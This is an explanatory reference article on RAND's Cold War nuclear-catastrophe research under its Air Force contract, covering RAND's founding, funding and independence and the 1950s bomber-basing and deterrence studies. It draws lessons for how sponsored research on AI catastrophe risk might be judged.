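# RAND's Cold War studies of nuclear catastrophe under Air Force contract, and what they show for research on AI

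## What was RAND, and why is it compared with AI research today?

RAND is a nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California. It grew out of a contract that the US Army Air Forces, which became the Air Force in 1947, signed with an aircraft manufacturer at the end of the Second World War. The Air Force remained its main source of money through the 1950s. In those years RAND's researchers studied how a nuclear war might begin, whether the threat of retaliation would prevent one, and what would remain of the country afterwards. As RAND's sponsor, the Air Force paid for this work under contract, and it would also have had to fight such a war.

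Governments now pay for research on whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe of comparable size. RAND's early work is one of the few precedents for this research, and enough of its record is public to judge how it went.

### From an aircraft company to a corporation

The idea for RAND came from General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces during the war. According to Hounshell's (1997) *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, Arnold believed that science had done much to build American air power, and that the partnership between scientists and the military would dissolve in peacetime unless somebody planned research years ahead. In October 1945 he met Edward Bowles of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the president of Douglas Aircraft and two Douglas engineers to work out a plan. *RAND Corporation*, a history by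 INFORMS, the professional society for operations research (the use of mathematics to improve military and other operations), dates the start of Project RAND to December 1945. By March 1946 it was a separate division of Douglas. The name is a contraction of "research and development".

RAND's first report, in May 1946, was about an artificial satellite, more than ten years before anyone launched one. The Army Air Forces gave the researchers three weeks. General Curtis LeMay was in a hurry because he knew the Navy had commissioned its own satellite studies, according to *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), an anniversary volume of essays from RAND. So from the first job, RAND's work on the distant future also helped its sponsor compete with another service.

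Douglas's managers came to think that housing the Air Force's advisers hurt the company's chances of selling aircraft to the Air Force, because of the apparent conflict of interest. RAND's researchers, for their part, were uncomfortable in a firm that existed to make products. RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation on 14 May 1948 and took over the Air Force contract on 1 November. A large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation helped it put up its own building. Its charter, quoted in RAND's *Our History*, commits it to the "public welfare and security of the United States of America". Under the contract, RAND promised the Air Force "independent objective analyses". RAND therefore had a public purpose and a single large customer whose interests would not always match that purpose.

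In less than two years the project had taken on more than two hundred professionals, including mathematicians, engineers, physicists, chemists, economists and psychologists. Researchers liked to call it a university without students. According to Hounshell, 29 percent of the research budget in the first half of 1949 went to missiles, 20 to electronics, 13 to aircraft, 12 to mathematics, 11 to social science, 9 to nuclear physics and 6 to economics. Most of the money went to hardware, although the economists later became one of RAND's most influential groups.

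Few of RAND's researchers knew much about military strategy. James Digby, who worked at RAND for forty years, recalled in the anniversary volume that a colleague had the library order the works of Sun Tzu, and that history could teach them only a limited amount about nuclear strategy. Hounshell writes that many of them saw their mission as saving the human race, and that the more fervently they believed this, the more fiercely they guarded their independence.

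### Deterrence, strikes and shelters

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive it. Even a country with many bombs has no second strike if one surprise attack could destroy them on the ground. In his 1961 budget message, President Kennedy promised forces that could survive a first strike, penetrate the enemy's defenses and inflict "unacceptable loss". The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted the message as one of the most authoritative statements of American policy.

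A country needs more than a few hydrogen bombs and bombers to deter an attack, a point that many informed people missed. One journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) calculated that even if the ten bombs were spread over ten sites, each with a shelter that could survive right up to the edge of the bomb crater, a bomber's chance of surviving an attack on that scale would be about one in a million. Survival was only one of six requirements he listed. The force had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, and its commanders had to be able to decide to retaliate and get the order out. The bombers then had to reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past its fighters and missiles, and destroy targets that the enemy might have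 sheltered or evacuated.

The bombers belonged to the Strategic Air Command, or SAC, the Air Force command that operated American long-range nuclear bombers and, later, land-based missiles. The bombers spent nearly all their time on the ground. They flew an average of 31 hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, according to a figure Wohlstetter took from 1956 Senate hearings.

Civil defense means protecting a population with shelters, evacuation, stockpiles and other non-military measures. RAND's 1958 study of the subject called it non-military defense. Besides saving lives, it affects deterrence, because people in shelters are harder to threaten. Wohlstetter thought a quite modest program could keep the damage from ten bombs on cities within tolerable limits, which was another reason ten bombs might not deter anyone.

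### Systems analysis

RAND's characteristic method was systems analysis, which compares whole military systems by cost and effect under different assumptions. *An Introduction to Systems Analysis* (Hoag, 1956), a talk to Air Force visitors, defined it as a systematic examination of a problem of choice that makes each step explicit wherever possible. *Military Systems Analysis* (Quade, 1963) divided the work into four stages: formulating the problem, searching for data, building a model and exploring its consequences, and interpreting the results.

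Formulating the problem turned out to be the hard part. Edwin Paxson led RAND's first large systems analysis, a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union, and his team ran calculations for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. By Hounshell's account, the result was a debacle. The model was designed to maximize damage per dollar in a single strike, so it ranked highest a mass of cheap bombers of Second World War type, which Air Force pilots hated. It also left out how little fissile material the United States had for making bombs. INFORMS credits the study with prompting advances in computing and in the mathematics of decisions. Both accounts can be right, since a model can be technically advanced and still optimize the wrong thing. RAND's researchers called the question of what to maximize, and who should decide, the specification problem. After a second very broad study, on air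 defense, also disappointed them, they gave up on a general science of air war and took on narrower questions, such as where to base the bombers.

### What an FFRDC is

Project RAND still exists, though it has been called Project AIR FORCE since 1976. It is now a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. An FFRDC is a privately run organization that does long-term research for a government sponsor when neither the sponsor's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet the need as well. It has access to sensitive government data that ordinary contractors do not get.

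*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a report for Congress, counts 41 such centers, sponsored by twelve federal agencies. Most are laboratories such as Los Alamos. Ten are "study and analysis centers", which produce advice, and RAND runs four of these: Project AIR FORCE, the Arroyo Center, the National Defense Research Institute and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center. The four did about $235 million of federally funded research in fiscal 2024, less than 1 percent of the total for all 41 centers.

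The term "federally funded research and development center" (FFRDC) dates from a memorandum of 1 November 1967. Until then, officials spoke of "federal contract research centers". The *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*, kept by the government's statistical office for science (NCSES), includes the memorandum's criteria. RAND was therefore not called an FFRDC in the 1950s, though it already had a dominant sponsor, a continuing contract and privileged access.

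Under the current rules, a center must operate in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", yet it must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, which reviews at least every five years whether it still needs the center. A long relationship gives researchers time and data for a difficult question, but it also gives them a customer they cannot easily afford to lose.

### Why people compare the two

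Experts and officials regularly compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every cognitive field) that also discusses how appropriate the analogy is. RAND's own staff make the comparison too. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider artificial general intelligence, or AGI (usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work). They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War rivalry and propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. It resembles maintaining a second-strike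 nuclear force, since both seek safety through the ability to absorb an attack.

These authors compare the technologies, or the strategies for living with them. One can also compare the research, because RAND's analysts studied, and AI researchers now study, a catastrophe that has not happened. In 1958, Wohlstetter complained that critics and defenders of American policy alike assumed a general thermonuclear war was extremely unlikely, whereas he thought the balance was precarious. Neither he nor they could work out a probability from past nuclear wars between armed rivals, because there had been none, and nobody has a record of civilizational catastrophes from AI to work from either.

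Even the parts of the problem that looked technical were hard to estimate. When some of Wohlstetter's colleagues reviewed old claims about missiles and aircraft, they found large errors, almost always optimistic ones. The estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957. Wohlstetter called choosing future weapons "wildly uncertain", even though engineers were already designing the ones he was writing about.

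The Air Force also had a stake in what RAND found. It had more reason than anyone to want to know whether its bombers would survive an attack, but an unwelcome answer could damage its plans, budgets and reputation. A government that pays for research on AI catastrophe may be in much the same position if it also wants its country to lead in AI. Frelinger and Mueller, for instance, want to avoid both strategic disaster and disruption to American technological progress. Those aims may be compatible, but a researcher who found that they conflicted would be bringing the sponsor bad news.

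RAND also has a place in the early history of AI, but the comparison with AI research today does not depend on it. In the 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote programs there that proved theorems in logic and played chess, though not well.

### Five tests of seriousness

The five tests below are meant to guard against calling research serious just because its subject is grave, or timid just because the military paid for it. The tests were devised for this reference and don't come from RAND or its historians. They measure seriousness, not accuracy, so a study could pass all five and still be wrong.

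1. Could researchers choose the question? Paxson's bombing study is a warning about what happens when careful people optimize the wrong quantity. The sponsor is not the only one who can narrow a question, however. RAND's researchers saw the Soviet Union as an enemy that could easily destroy the United States, and Hounshell argues that assumptions of this kind shaped which problems they picked and how they approached them.

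2. Could they see the facts? The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military research, wrote in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely. Two years earlier Bruno Augenstein, who had access to secret weapons data at RAND, had already based a missile program on the expectation of a compact and very powerful one. Blackett was no less able; he had only public information. But access had a price, because Augenstein's report stayed secret until 1974 and the public could not check it.

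3. Did they follow it to the worst outcome? A study may name a catastrophe on its first page and then model something milder. For nuclear war, the test is whether researchers went beyond the count of destroyed targets to the failure of retaliation, the dead, and what the survivors would live on. INFORMS concedes that the typical systems analysis of the 1950s and early 1960s handled political, social and psychological effects poorly, and often left them out.

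4. Could they report what the sponsor disliked? Telling the sponsor in a closed briefing is one thing and telling Congress or the public is another, and a center may be free to do the first and not the second. Censorship is also not the only obstacle. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst who wrote in RAND's anniversary volume, remembered that people with radical ideas had to get past skeptical colleagues and a nervous management before they could argue with the Air Force at all.

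5. Did anyone with power act? Good evidence would be a base that moved, an order that changed or money that Congress voted, together with some sign that the decision-maker knew the research and relied on it. The test is a little unfair to researchers, who do not command bombers, and officials sometimes do what a study recommends for reasons of their own. But a warning that changes nothing leaves the danger where it was.

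## What did the Air Force contract let RAND decide for itself?

RAND drew up its own research program, hired whom it liked, started studies that nobody in the Air Force had ordered, and could turn down Air Force requests. The Air Force kept control of the money and the classified information, and it could always repeat a request that RAND had turned down. RAND described the arrangement at least twice, some forty years apart, first mostly in terms of budgets and requirements and later in terms of trust.

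### The wording of the mandate

The earlier description is a talk from about 1955, in which a RAND speaker read out parts of Air Force Regulation 20-9, which set out RAND's job. Project RAND was a continuing program of research on "the broad subject of air warfare", meant to recommend "preferred methods, techniques, and instrumentalities" to the Air Force. This wording came from General LeMay's office in 1946. RAND and the Air Force understood "preferred" in the economist's sense, as the method that does a given job for the least money or does the most with a given budget. The speaker explained that, on this reading, Project RAND existed to help the Air Force get the most out of its appropriations.

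The promise of "independent objective analyses" comes from a second passage of the same regulation. Hounshell, relying on a 1960 memorandum by Wohlstetter, quotes those words as part of the contract. His quotation has a gap in the middle and seems to join the two passages that the speaker read from the regulation. The same language may have appeared in both documents. The difference matters because the Air Force could rewrite a regulation without asking RAND, whereas a contract binds both parties.

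The mandate was broad enough to cover the relative value of alternative strategies as well as equipment, so an analyst could question how the Air Force meant to fight. But the purpose of the work was to help the Air Force with its development plans and operations. Neither the mandate nor this purpose covered the civilian population, and a study of how survivors would feed themselves would have been hard to present as advice on air warfare.

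### Who chose the topics

While Project RAND belonged to Douglas, an advisory council of aircraft company executives governed it. After 1948, a board of trustees from industry, public life and the universities set the RAND Corporation's policy. A management committee of the director, his associates and the heads of the seven technical divisions kept the research program under review. The Air Force's Directorate of Development Planning administered the project.

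According to Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, each division head received a budget to spend as he saw fit, including on staff. John Williams, who ran the mathematics division, persuaded LeMay that the project needed social scientists as well as engineers. Williams also paid the mathematician John von Neumann a retainer of $200 a month, an average salary at the time, for any thoughts he had about a general theory of war while shaving. Another group of mathematicians modeled how drugs flow through the bloodstream, a study that an Air Force officer probably would not have ordered. In the process, they found a way to solve a class of equations that later helped describe the paths of intercontinental missiles.

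In about 1954 the Air Force set up a Military Advisory Group of senior officers, including the directors of plans and intelligence, which met with RAND's staff twice a year. The main agencies of the Air Staff, the service's headquarters, sent the group a list of long-range problems they thought suitable for RAND, which had already started or scheduled work on most of them. The speaker took this as a sign of how well the two sides understood each other. It is weaker evidence of independence, because RAND's researchers could have arrived at the same problems either by choosing freely or by learning what their customer wanted. RAND studies that no Air Force office had thought to request would be stronger evidence.

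RAND chose its research subjects in different ways. Strategic bombing came first, partly because many of the early staff had worked for aircraft companies and partly because the Air Force had urgent purchasing decisions to make. General Carl Spaatz suggested air defense in late 1946, and the Air Force's scientific advisers consulted RAND before endorsing his suggestion. RAND took up tactical air war because it expected the Air Force to face hard decisions there.

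By the time of the talk, RAND was also turning to the study of limited wars and the use of air power in foreign policy. The speaker explained that a full-scale thermonuclear war might be growing less likely as both sides built up large stocks of weapons. So when RAND's managers planned ahead on their own initiative, they did not always focus on the worst case.

Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* credits General Arnold with writing two freedoms into the original agreement. RAND could initiate research as well as respond to requests, and it could turn down proposals that did not suit the strengths of its staff. The second freedom let RAND refuse work only because it lacked the skills, which was the reason it gave when the Air Force asked it to study logistics in about 1954. The speaker admitted that RAND had almost no competence in the field and had recommended that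 another organization do the work. The Air Force came back with what he called "compelling arguments", and RAND set up a logistics program. The Air Materiel Command was soon asking it to expand into maintenance faster than it had planned.

RAND's freedom to keep studying an unfashionable subject probably mattered more than its right to refuse work. In the early 1950s the Pentagon trusted spy planes far more than satellites, yet the Air Force let RAND continue Project Feed Back, a study of a satellite that would send television pictures to Earth. The Air Force later used the project's 1954 report as the blueprint for its first reconnaissance satellite.

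The program was "continuing", but RAND and the Air Force still had to agree on its terms and budget. The Air Force froze the budget in 1959, and in 1962 it tried to tighten the terms but backed down.

### Access and release

RAND's analysts had many sources of first-hand knowledge. By the time of the talk, RAND teams had worked with the Air Force in Japan, Korea and Europe. One of the associate directors lived in Washington to stay in touch with headquarters, and about 35 people visited the Santa Monica offices every day. The speaker called such knowledge a prerequisite for any useful analysis.

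The government could still exclude RAND's researchers from a project they had inspired. Two of them, Amrom Katz and Merton Davies, had argued tirelessly for reconnaissance from space. A colleague, Richard Raymond, had proposed a satellite that would take ordinary photographs and drop the film back to earth, but the Air Force thought this too slow. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the government adopted the idea, put the program under the CIA and falsely announced that it had canceled the satellite. Invention & Technology reports that nobody ever told Katz and Davies that the program had continued. Katz talked so much about space reconnaissance that people might have become suspicious if he had suddenly stopped.

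RAND's results went to the Air Force first, through personal contact, briefings, formal recommendations and reports. RAND also issued more than 180 research memoranda in a single year, mostly for technical people and working-level officers. Other agencies and contractors could have copies only if they were on an approved distribution list. The Air Force encouraged RAND to publish its unclassified work, and RAND's staff wrote about 100 such papers a year, most of which were published. RAND placed unclassified reports in forty libraries around the country as well.

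According to the speaker, the contract let RAND arrange to turn reports that "should be made widely available" into books. RAND had published sixteen by then, many of them on Soviet affairs and mathematics. He did not explain who decided which reports met that description. For most work on nuclear war, secrecy rules would have determined whether a report could be published before anyone's opinion of its findings mattered.

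### "A partnership of trust"

By 1996 RAND was describing the same arrangement more warmly. Brent Bradley, who directed Project AIR FORCE, opened RAND's anniversary volume with an essay called "A Partnership of Trust". He listed the founders' principles: a broad mandate with an emphasis on the long term, close contact with the Air Force without subordination to it, and RAND's freedom to choose its own subjects "as much as possible". Their spirit of trust struck him most.

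Bradley wrote his account for a celebration, and the Air Force was his own program's customer. The passages of the regulation that the speaker read in about 1955 give RAND a broad subject and call for independent analysis, but do not give it the right to choose its topics. That freedom rested on habit and on the less visible terms that Invention & Technology attributes to Arnold. Bradley's account has some support, since the Air Force did keep paying for research that challenged its plans. But this kind of trust is hard to write into a contract, and it can weaken when the officers who extended it move on.

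### The loan, the guarantee and the fee

Arnold and LeMay found $10 million in unspent wartime funds, enough to start Project RAND without a new appropriation. RAND's separation from Douglas also needed the sponsor's approval, which the Air Force's chief of staff gave in February 1948, according to INFORMS.

As a new corporation with one main customer and little property, RAND needed money to pay salaries before the Air Force paid it. Besides its interest-free loan, the Ford Foundation guaranteed a loan from a private bank, promising to cover the debt if RAND could not. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, puts the resulting operating capital at $1 million and says Ford expanded its loan in 1952 so that RAND could branch out into subjects such as computers and social problems. Prasad and Schneider call Ford's early money a grant, but Hounshell also describes a loan. Ford's help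 let RAND leave Douglas without becoming a branch of the Air Force, though the Air Force still paid for most of the research.

RAND's other source of independence was the contract fee. Under a typical government research contract of this kind, the sponsor repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. As a nonprofit, RAND had no owners to take the fee as profit, so it kept the money. In about 1955 it was using its earnings from government contracts to pay for most of what the speaker called "some related private research". RAND could spend this money on a question without persuading any officer that the question mattered.

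Even this money depended on the government. GAO, Congress's audit office, later found that agencies differed significantly in the fees they allowed nonprofits. The Army and Navy generally looked at what an organization needed, while the Air Force's practice varied. A sponsor could therefore curb a center's private research by trimming its fee, without objecting to any particular study.

RAND could choose many of its own topics on the Air Force's money, as long as they concerned air warfare. It could also use its own savings to fund topics it chose. It might need those savings for a subject such as civil defense, which did not fit easily under "air warfare".

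### The Air Force's share

In the 1950s, Air Force contracts made up 56 percent of RAND's work and other sponsors 7 percent, according to Prasad and Schneider, who cite Smith's *The RAND Corporation* (1966). They write that the remaining 37 percent was free for RAND's own agenda in basic research. They also cite Smith for the Air Force's share of RAND's outside funding, which fell from 95 percent when RAND started to 68 percent in 1959 as RAND found other customers.

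The two sets of figures measure shares of different things, so they do not flatly contradict each other. If the 37 percent had no outside sponsor, the Air Force sponsored 56 of the other 63 percent, or about 89 percent of the sponsored work, which falls between 95 and 68 percent.

It is unclear who paid for the other 37 percent of RAND's work. Prasad and Schneider write that contract profits funded the basic research, but RAND would then have needed a fee of about 59 cents on every dollar of the 63 percent that was sponsored. No government agency is likely to have agreed to that, and it does not fit the speaker's modest phrase "some related private research".

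A likelier explanation is that the second set of figures is based on who asked for the work, not who paid for it. The 37 percent would then be studies that RAND started itself, many of them with Air Force money. This is a guess, and the two sets cannot be reconciled as they stand. The first set is the better guide to RAND's financial dependence because it is plainly about money. In 1959, about two-thirds of RAND's outside funding still came from one customer.

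Time's *Defense Top Hand at Rand* reported that Frank Collbohm, RAND's president until 1967, put 95 percent of its "brainpower" into military research. This figure is easy to confuse with the previous two, but it measures effort instead of money and includes military work for any client.

### How to tell who paid for a report

The covers of RAND's publications help show who paid for them. The cover of *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) has the number RM-1829-1-PR, where RM stands for research memorandum and PR for Project RAND. A statement inside lists the contract number and the headquarters office that monitored the work. According to the statement, the Air Force supported the research under Project RAND, but the views are not official Air Force policy.

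The contract number on this copy of the 1957 memorandum contains "67", which is normally the fiscal year in the Pentagon's numbering. The statement therefore probably comes from a later reissue and names a later contract than the one that paid for the original work.

A number beginning with P marks a different kind of document, the personal paper. *Early RAND* (Digby 2001), a collection of reminiscences from RAND's alumni bulletin, is numbered P-8055. RAND explains inside the cover that such papers are their authors' personal products, that they do not report the results of sponsored research, and that nobody has formally reviewed them. That wording is from 2001 and may not match the rules of the 1950s. A P number is also little evidence of where an author got his knowledge, since an analyst could spend years on a secret Air Force study and then write a personal paper on the same subject.

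### Did steady money produce the freedom?

Prasad and Schneider argue that stable funding put RAND in a privileged position. Air Force contracts covered its running costs, the surplus paid for basic research, and that research improved the applied work that earned the next contract. RAND's experience after it took on more clients gives this argument some support. Each new client had its own standards and its own tolerance for RAND's loose style. New contracts took more effort to start, and managers found it harder to schedule researchers' time. If a single dominant sponsor had been the main threat to RAND's freedom, more sponsors should have made it freer. But RAND was also growing, losing people to the Pentagon, and attracting political attacks in those years, so the change in funding was only one possible cause of these difficulties.

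Hounshell instead traces RAND's independence to the enormous prestige scientists had after the war, which they used to demand abundant money with few conditions. The generals had seen for themselves what civilian scientists could do. Against Air Force doctrine, the scientists had proposed stripping the armor from B-29 bombers over the Pacific, and more of the planes came home because they flew faster. This explains why officers accepted such generous terms in 1946, but it doesn't explain as well why they still accepted them ten years later, when RAND's conclusions were causing them trouble.

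The Air Force was also young, and it soon became the dominant branch of the military, with money to spend on ideas and rivals to outdo. Its budget shrank between 1955 and 1960, both absolutely and relative to the rest of defense, and RAND's budget was frozen in 1959. Prasad and Schneider suspect that the freeze resulted from both the cuts and the quarrels over RAND's findings. If they are right, a sponsor short of money is also less patient with unwelcome research, and the two effects are hard to separate.

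The Air Force also had few alternatives in 1946 if it disliked RAND's terms. Smith (1967), in *The future of the not-for-profit corporations*, explained that the government had urgent tasks but no staff of its own to do them, and that civil service rules made it hard to recruit any. Commercial firms raised the problem of conflicts of interest.

By late 1961 the Air Force had many research organizations to choose from. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* counted more than 350 nonprofits founded since the war, most of them working on missiles, electronics or atomic technology. A general shortage of research organizations therefore cannot explain why the Air Force backed down in 1962. But it could not easily replace RAND's staff or its more than fifteen years of connected studies.

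RAND's bargaining power came partly from the steady funding that had paid for those years. Funding was not enough by itself, because the other military services set up centers on RAND's model and, in Hounshell's judgment, none matched it. The conditions of 1946 seem to have won RAND its freedom, and the long contract then gave it time to become too useful for the Air Force to discipline.

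## How did a question about air bases become a study of how deterrence could fail?

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. Its first jet bombers could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back without refueling, so it planned to send them from bases closer to the enemy. According to Carl Builder's essay in RAND's anniversary volume, the Air Force expected a list of bases and bomber assignments that would make its attack as effective as possible. Its planners assumed they would get enough warning to launch before Soviet bombs fell. Albert Wohlstetter and a few colleagues doubted this, and asked instead which bombers could still fly after a Soviet surprise attack.

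Two working papers from 1952 show the question changing. When RAND's target analysts wanted a list of SAC's overseas bases, RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) supplied one. It warned that neither this list nor the one SAC planned to use was likely to be the best, and that dropping some of the vulnerable bases might be an improvement. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) examined a main argument for being close to the enemy, that a force based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force could from home. They knew the Air Force gave this advantage great weight, but asked whether it mattered.

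By 1954 the team had concluded that high strike rates mattered less than they had in the Second World War. Conventional bombs did their damage gradually and the enemy kept repairing it, so bombers had to strike often. One atomic bomb could destroy a target, and a high strike rate was no use if the enemy destroyed the bombers on their runways first.

### The plan and its rivals

The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266), appeared in April 1954 (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954). It started from the force that the Air Force had planned for 1956, which was mainly about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refueling, but the American bases were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industry. In peacetime most of the bombers would sit on 30 bases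 in the United States. Once war began, nearly all the combat-ready B-47s would fly overseas and wait several days before their first strike.

Soviet light bombers could reach about a third of the overseas operating bases, and medium bombers could reach the rest. Five-sixths of the overseas bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor.

Wohlstetter and his colleagues called the plan ingenious and thought it had suited a period when the Soviet Union had few atomic weapons, but they objected to keeping it once the Soviet Union had more.

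The team compared four ways of basing the same bombers:

- on overseas bases close to the Soviet Union, with better defenses than the Air Force had planned
- on overseas bases farther back
- in the United States, with tanker aircraft refueling them in the air
- in the United States, with stops on the ground at overseas refueling bases

For each system, the team worked out the cost of destroying a set of Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers were attacking SAC. The result depended mainly on how far the base was from its targets, from the best places to enter Soviet air defenses, from its source of supplies, and from the airfields where the enemy could launch an attack. A base near its targets needed less fuel and fewer tankers, but was also near the enemy's bombers.

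### An illustrative survival calculation

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the number of bases matters, and why the team looked beyond it. Suppose 500 bombers are parked on 30 bases and an enemy fires 60 weapons, two at each base. Each weapon has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying all the bombers at its base. The chance that both weapons aimed at a base fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so on average 500 × 0.04 = 20 bombers survive. But all the bombers on a base survive or are destroyed together, so the actual number can differ widely from the average. The chance that no bomber survives is 0.96 to the power of 30, or about 29 percent.

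If the 500 bombers are instead spread over 100 bases, five to a base, the same 60 weapons can reach only 60 bases, so the 200 bombers on the other 40 are safe. On average, a fifth of the 300 bombers under attack also survive, which is 60 more, for a total of 260.

Spreading the bombers out therefore helps a great deal, until the enemy builds more weapons. With 200 weapons it can again aim two at every base, and the average number of surviving bombers falls back to 20. But if 80 percent of the bombers can take off before the weapons arrive, 400 escape this first attack whether the enemy fires 60 weapons or 600.

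### What the real study added

The actual study had to consider warning, refueling and cost, which the example leaves out or assumes. Wohlstetter and his colleagues estimated that an attack with 120 Soviet bombs on the American bases could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers if SAC had too little warning. With adequate warning, most crews could fly their aircraft away, and the loss would fall below 20 percent. But many of the bases were too close to the edge of the planned radar network to get that warning.

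Overseas, evacuation would hardly work because warning times were very short and the enemy could attack, or pretend to attack, so often that crews could not keep taking off. One package of defenses, made up of shelters, radar, interceptors and local dispersal, added 30 percent to the cost of each bomber bought but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 percent. Its success still depended on how many bombs the enemy had and how large they were.

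The obvious alternative was to fly from the United States and refuel in the air, but this was very expensive. A B-47 system that used tankers to reach targets 3,600 nautical miles away cost three times as much as one operating at its unrefueled radius, and ten times as much at 5,200 miles. In one calculation of a summer campaign against Soviet industry, the air-refueled force cost 3.2 times as much as a ground-refueled one. Refueling on the ground was cheaper because a refueling base added only about 15 percent to the cost of buying and running a wing of B-47s for three years.

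Refueling at overseas bases was also much safer than operating from them, since a bomber would stop near enemy territory for only two or three hours. The team wanted to have more refueling bases than the traffic required and to use them irregularly, so that the enemy would usually bomb empty runways.

The compromise of moving the overseas bases farther back did worst, because it needed expensive refueling and still left the bombers exposed. The bases close to the Soviet Union performed tolerably if the enemy used 30 bombs against them, but with 120 bombs the system became as expensive as refueling in the air. The cost of the ground-refueled system depended much less on the number of bombs. This was a large part of the case for it, because nobody knew how many bombs the Soviet Union would have.

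The team therefore recommended keeping the bombers at home, well inside the radar network, and sending them through overseas refueling bases, with tankers as a supplement. It also wanted a faster evacuation plan, separate from the plan for launching an attack. The United States would keep nearly all the overseas sites it had planned but use most of them for refueling.

The team acknowledged that it considered only bombers the Air Force already planned to have, and that most of its calculations used a single set of industrial targets. Overseas operating bases had an advantage against other targets, such as enemy supply lines, where the bombing schedule might have to change quickly. In the 1954 report, the team still scored each system by how cheaply it could destroy Soviet industry, so the report was mainly a study of how to fight after being attacked. RAND gave deterrence a much larger place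 in the next report.

### How the Air Force responded

RAND's next report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), known as R-290, recounts on its opening page how the first study reached the Air Force. In 1952, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the work. RAND finished the first phase in 1953 and briefed the Air Staff and several Air Force commands extensively on the results. A special Air Staff committee then wrote its own analysis of the study, dated 1 September 1953. RAND later cited this analysis as one of several studies that had concluded a feasible attack on SAC would be devastating. So it seems at least some people at Air Force headquarters accepted the danger, whether or not they agreed with the remedy.

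Builder remembered a fight over the team's proposal to move the bombers, which would have required the Air Force to abandon or harden many of its overseas bases. The idea was "unpopular with many in the Air Force", and Wohlstetter's team did not endear itself to its opponents by pressing the case aggressively. Builder doesn't name the opponents. SAC had the most to change, since its crews would have carried out the old plan. But its staff had helped the researchers, and it already had a plan to evacuate its American bases, so it had not simply ignored the danger.

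Accounts differ on how much the Air Force adopted and when. James Digby, writing in the same RAND volume as Builder, says the Air Force resisted the recommendations at the time but heeded them later. For example, he says that in about 1960 it changed the Atlas missile's launcher from an above-ground structure to a protected underground silo, after Harry Rowen, who co-wrote the basing study, argued for the change.

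The documents from the 1950s describe earlier and more gradual change. By the time the 1954 report came out, the Air Force had stopped planning to operate all its medium bombers from overseas bases. It expected to keep some wings in the United States and send them through refueling stops, much as the team recommended. By 1956 the Air Force was already carrying out some of RAND's newer recommendations, according to RAND, which still considered the force extremely vulnerable.

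Part of the disagreement is about what RAND had recommended. Digby sums up the advice as hardening structures. But in 1954 Wohlstetter's team thought hardening was useful for fuel stores and other fixed equipment and could not protect bombers against large bombs. The team mainly proposed refueling stops and evacuation. So the Air Force seems to have started changing how it used its bases fairly early and accepted expensive protective structures later.

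RAND's influence on the changes in Air Force planning is harder to judge. The 1954 report itself attributed them to the growing Soviet nuclear stockpile. RAND had been giving briefings for at least a year by then, and these may have helped, but officers could have drawn the same conclusion from the intelligence reports.

### From bases to deterrence

Missiles soon made the first study's solution look temporary. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the defenses proposed for the 1950s, including those they had recommended themselves, would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile that arrived with essentially no warning. Bomber crews cannot escape an attack by taking off if they do not know it is coming.

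RAND completed R-290 for the Air Force's Director of Plans in September 1956. The report began by arguing that many people measured deterrence wrongly, by comparing the two sides' bombers before a war instead of comparing what the Soviet Union could destroy with what the United States would have left. R-290 warned that a large but unprotected force could even provoke a war, because if the enemy could win only by striking first, "it would become imperative for him to try".

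A team that included engineers, meteorologists and Air Force officers tested the American force by planning Soviet attacks on maps. They chose routes and altitudes, allowed for winds and navigation errors, and assumed that some bombers would turn back. The table shows some of the results.

| Year of attack | Soviet attack | Result for American forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 148 bombers, on routes that avoid most radar | 95 percent of aircraft lost |
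| 1956 | 56 bombers, most of them approaching singly | 86 percent of SAC's bombers damaged or destroyed |
| 1956 | 300 bombers, on fairly direct routes | 37 percent of the force evacuated, with hardly any aircraft ready for combat |
| 1961 | 500 bombers, detected by radar in the far north | Most aircraft survive, but only 12 percent take off ready for combat |
| 1961 | 300 bombers, flying around the northern radar line | Slightly more than 30 percent of bombers survive |
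| 1961 | 250 intercontinental missiles | About 70 percent of bombers and tankers damaged |

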